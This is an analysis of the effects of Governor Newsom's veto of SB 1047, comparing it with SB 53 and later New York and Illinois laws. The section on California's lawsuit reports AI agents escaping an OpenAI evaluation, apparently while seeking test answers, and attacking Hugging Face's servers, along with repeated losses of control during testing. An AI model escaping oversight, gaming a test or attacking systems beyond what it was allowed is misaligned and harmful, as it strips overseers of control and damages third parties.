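In his veto message, Newsom (2024) objected that the bill covered only the largest models, although smaller ones might prove just as dangerous, and that it ignored whether companies were using a system in high-risk settings. He thought the bill could give people "a false sense of security". But he rejected the view that there was no problem to solve, and wrote that a California-only approach "may well be warranted".

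SB 53 casts doubt on the first reason. It too applies only to developers of very large models, and most of its duties fall only on companies with more than $500 million in annual revenue. San Francisco Public Press' *California's AI Safety Law Beats New York's to Finish Line* (2025) counts just five such companies in the Bay Area. If Newsom's main objection had been that size is a poor guide to danger, he should have vetoed SB 53 as well. The two bills differ much more in what they require of those companies, so the burden on California's AI industry probably mattered more to him. He also raises that concern in his veto message, which he opens by noting that the state is home to 32 of the world's 50 leading AI companies.

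### Could he have signed it?

Newsom had until 30 September to sign or veto the bill. If he had done neither, it would have become law without his signature, so one person could have changed the outcome by doing nothing. The Hill describes weeks of doubt about what he would do, but his public remarks leaned towards a veto. At a conference on 17 September, he expressed concern about a chilling effect on developers who share their models openly.

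Both sides had lobbied Newsom hard. Anthropic wrote that the bill's benefits probably outweighed its costs, though it found some parts "concerning or ambiguous", according to West Hawaii Today's *Gavin Newsom vetoes California's contentious AI safety bill* (2024). Elon Musk and the AI researchers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio supported it. OpenAI, Google, Meta and former House Speaker Nancy Pelosi opposed it, and 165 companies and organisations registered their opposition. Eight Californian members of Congress wrote to him that the risks were "hypothetical", according to the local news site Mission Local.

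The letter is documented, but its effect on Newsom isn't, and he disagreed with its central claim in his veto message. The evidence is better that he was influenced by Fei-Fei Li, a Stanford computer scientist who had publicly criticised the bill that August. When Newsom announced the veto, he named her among the experts who would advise him on what to do instead. But he may simply have chosen an adviser who already agreed with him. Speculation that wealthy donors or a future presidential campaign decided the matter is weaker still, because Newsom would have had the same donors and ambitions if he had sincerely thought it a bad bill.

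Levy's test for overlooked options counts against treating a signature as a minimal rewrite, because Newsom had considered signing and his reasons for refusing would still have applied. A smaller change would have been for him to sign in return for a promise to soften the bill the following year, as New York's governor, Kathy Hochul, did with a similar bill in December 2025. Newsom could have made such a deal with Wiener, who later accepted far deeper cuts to SB 53.

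The legislature was unlikely to override the veto. An override needs two-thirds of each house, or 54 votes in the Assembly and 27 in the Senate. The bill had enough support in the Senate but was six votes short in the Assembly, and the legislature had not overridden a veto for more than forty years. FastDemocracy's record of the bill, *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act*, ends with "Consideration of Governor's veto pending".

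### Which provisions came back?

Three states have since passed laws on the most advanced models. California's SB 53 took effect in January 2026. New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 take effect in January 2027.

| Provision of SB 1047 | What happened to it |
|---|---|
| Published safety plans | Returned in all three laws |
| Incident reports within 72 hours | Returned in New York; California allows 15 days and covers fewer incidents |
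| Protection for whistleblowers | Returned in SB 53, but for fewer employees and no contractors |
| Plans for a public computing cluster | Returned in SB 53 |
| Yearly independent audits from 2026 | Came later, in Illinois, from 2028 |
| Penalties of up to 10 or 30 per cent of compute costs | Shrank to at most $1 million per violation in SB 53 |
| Attorney general's access to full safety plans | Missing from SB 53 |
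| Ability to shut models down | Missing from SB 53 |
| Ban on releasing unreasonably dangerous models | Missing from SB 53 |
| Identity checks on customers who rent enough compute to train such models | Missing from SB 53 |

The veto doesn't explain all of these losses, because legislators restored some provisions in 2025 and then removed them. San Francisco Public Press reports that earlier drafts of SB 53 included independent audits and fines of up to $10 million. The July draft also required companies to report the theft of a model's weights (the numbers that determine how it behaves) if the theft could create a safety risk. By September the audits were gone, the maximum fine was $1 million, and companies had to report a theft only if it led to injury or death. The governor's office took part in the discussions, but nobody has taken responsibility for the edits. California's lack of mandatory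 audits therefore depended on a late deletion in 2025 as well as on the veto.

California has since moved back towards SB 1047. On 9 September 2026 Newsom signed two laws on AI auditing. According to Xinhua's *California enacts new AI auditing laws* (2026), they set criteria for independent verification bodies and create a register of auditors by 2029. These rules apply to auditors and do not in themselves require developers to hire one. Nine days later Newsom told state agencies to develop safety rules. LAist's *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans* (2026) describes the order as reviving parts of the bill he had vetoed.

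### Are the later laws effects of the veto?

If Newsom had signed SB 1047, later developments would probably have brought the law closer to today's. The companies that got SB 53 cut back in 2025 would have had even more reason to seek amendments to a stricter law already in force. Since the veto, New York, Illinois and California have been restoring parts of what it removed. Both tendencies reduce the difference between signing and vetoing the bill, so the veto's effect on whether states regulate advanced AI at all was probably small and is shrinking.

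But the later laws are not independent evidence of what would have happened without the veto, because the veto helped produce them. In June 2025, the experts Newsom appointed published *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Joint California Policy Working Group on AI Frontier Models). About three weeks later, Wiener expanded SB 53 to follow the report's recommendations (Senator Scott Wiener, *Senator Wiener Expands AI Bill Into Landmark Transparency Measure*). If SB 1047 had become law, California would not have needed SB 53, and New York and Illinois might have copied SB 1047's audits and heavy penalties, or waited to see how they worked.

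The Carnegie Endowment finds that later bills in California, New York and Michigan emphasize transparency more and liability less, partly because of the controversy over SB 1047. That controversy began months before the veto and would have happened even if Newsom had signed the bill. Legislators elsewhere might have preferred a milder approach either way, though a stricter law that worked in California would have been a strong argument against that approach.

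### Would SB 1047 have helped California sue OpenAI?

In July 2026 hundreds of AI agents escaped from an OpenAI test and attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, for about two and a half days. California sued OpenAI on 16 November. The heading of the California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* cites the state's unfair competition and public nuisance laws, both far older than modern AI, but not SB 53. In August a state official had told legislators that the attack "did not meet the threshold" for a report under SB 53.

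Florida had already sued OpenAI in June, also under consumer protection and public nuisance law, so a state could sue an AI company without a law like SB 1047. The vetoed bill would still have added to California's case in several ways.

The first is reporting. SB 1047 defined a safety incident to include a model "autonomously engaging in behavior other than at the request of a user", if this demonstrably raised the risk of a critical harm. Wiener told Mission Local that he believed the bill would have covered the attack. He was running for Congress and had a motive to say so, but the bill's wording dates from 2024, so his reading isn't just hindsight. OpenAI could have replied that agents looking for the answers to a test did not make mass casualties more likely.

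SB 1047 would also have given the state more information. The complaint alleges that OpenAI answered subpoenas with little more than public information, blog posts and redacted messages. It also cites OpenAI's admission that it lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. Under the bill, the attorney general could have demanded the full safety plan and any audit report, and OpenAI would have had to report each of those incidents that met the bill's definition of a safety incident.

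Penalties could also have been larger under SB 1047. The bill allowed a $100 million penalty for a single violation involving a model that cost $1 billion to train. The unfair competition law allows up to $2,500 per violation, so California would need to prove 40,000 violations to collect the same amount. To collect under SB 1047, the state would have had to show that OpenAI broke a duty in the bill, such as the duty to take reasonable care to prevent critical harms, and that the break-in damaged property or threatened public safety.

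The ban on releasing dangerous models would not have helped, because it exempted training and reasonable evaluation, and the agents escaped during an evaluation. An audit might also have come too late to expose the weaknesses. The bill required the first one in 2026 but set no date within the year, so the auditor might not have finished by July.

### Could signing have backfired?

A stricter law might have provoked Congress to override (preempt) state AI rules. SB 53 became a top target in Washington as soon as Newsom signed it, according to The New Republic's *Risk Assessment*, and SB 1047 would have been a more tempting one. It would also have been in force in the first half of 2025, when Republicans in Congress tried to impose a ten-year ban on enforcing state AI laws.

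The Senate removed that proposal by 99 votes to 1. The margin exaggerates the opposition, because a compromise had collapsed only the day before, but SB 1047 would still have had to change many senators' votes for preemption to pass. In December 2025 President Trump ordered the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court. But an executive order can't repeal state laws, and by December 2026 Congress had not passed a law overriding them. Preemption in 2025 would therefore have been possible but unlikely, even if SB 1047 had become law.

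A court seems more likely to have blocked only part of SB 1047. In December 2025 xAI challenged another Californian law, which requires companies to describe their training data, arguing that it destroys trade secrets (Bloomberg Law, *xAI Sues California Attorney General Over Training Data Law*, 2025). Companies could have challenged SB 1047's publication rules on similar grounds. But the bill let them remove trade secrets from what they published, and a ruling against publication would not necessarily have ended the audits or the duty to report incidents.

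### Timing, content and enforcement

A former OpenAI employee gave Mission Local a rough estimate that states would be some two years further along in regulating AI if Newsom had signed the bill. The difference in compliance dates is similar. Published safety plans would have become compulsory in January 2025 instead of January 2026, and audits in 2026 instead of 2028. Two years is a short delay for most laws, but in AI it was long enough to go from the chatbots of 2024 to agents that can break into another company's servers.

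The veto's effect on the content of regulation was probably larger and may last longer. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* describes an emerging consensus on publishing safety frameworks, and a future federal law may well start from that consensus. If SB 1047 had been in force, legislators would have had a working example of compulsory audits and of penalties that grow with the size of the model. It is uncertain how much of that example would have survived two years of lobbying. Since August 2026, even OpenAI has asked California to strengthen SB 53 (Constantin 2026, *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*), so the remaining gap between SB 53 and SB 1047 could close quickly.

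SB 1047 differed most from what replaced it in enforcement, which is also where the evidence is thinnest. In February 2026 a watchdog accused OpenAI of breaking SB 53, which OpenAI disputed, and in August the chair of the Assembly's privacy committee said it was unclear whether anyone was complying with the law. SB 1047 might have gone unenforced too, but an attorney general willing to sue OpenAI under a general nuisance law would probably have used a law written for the purpose.
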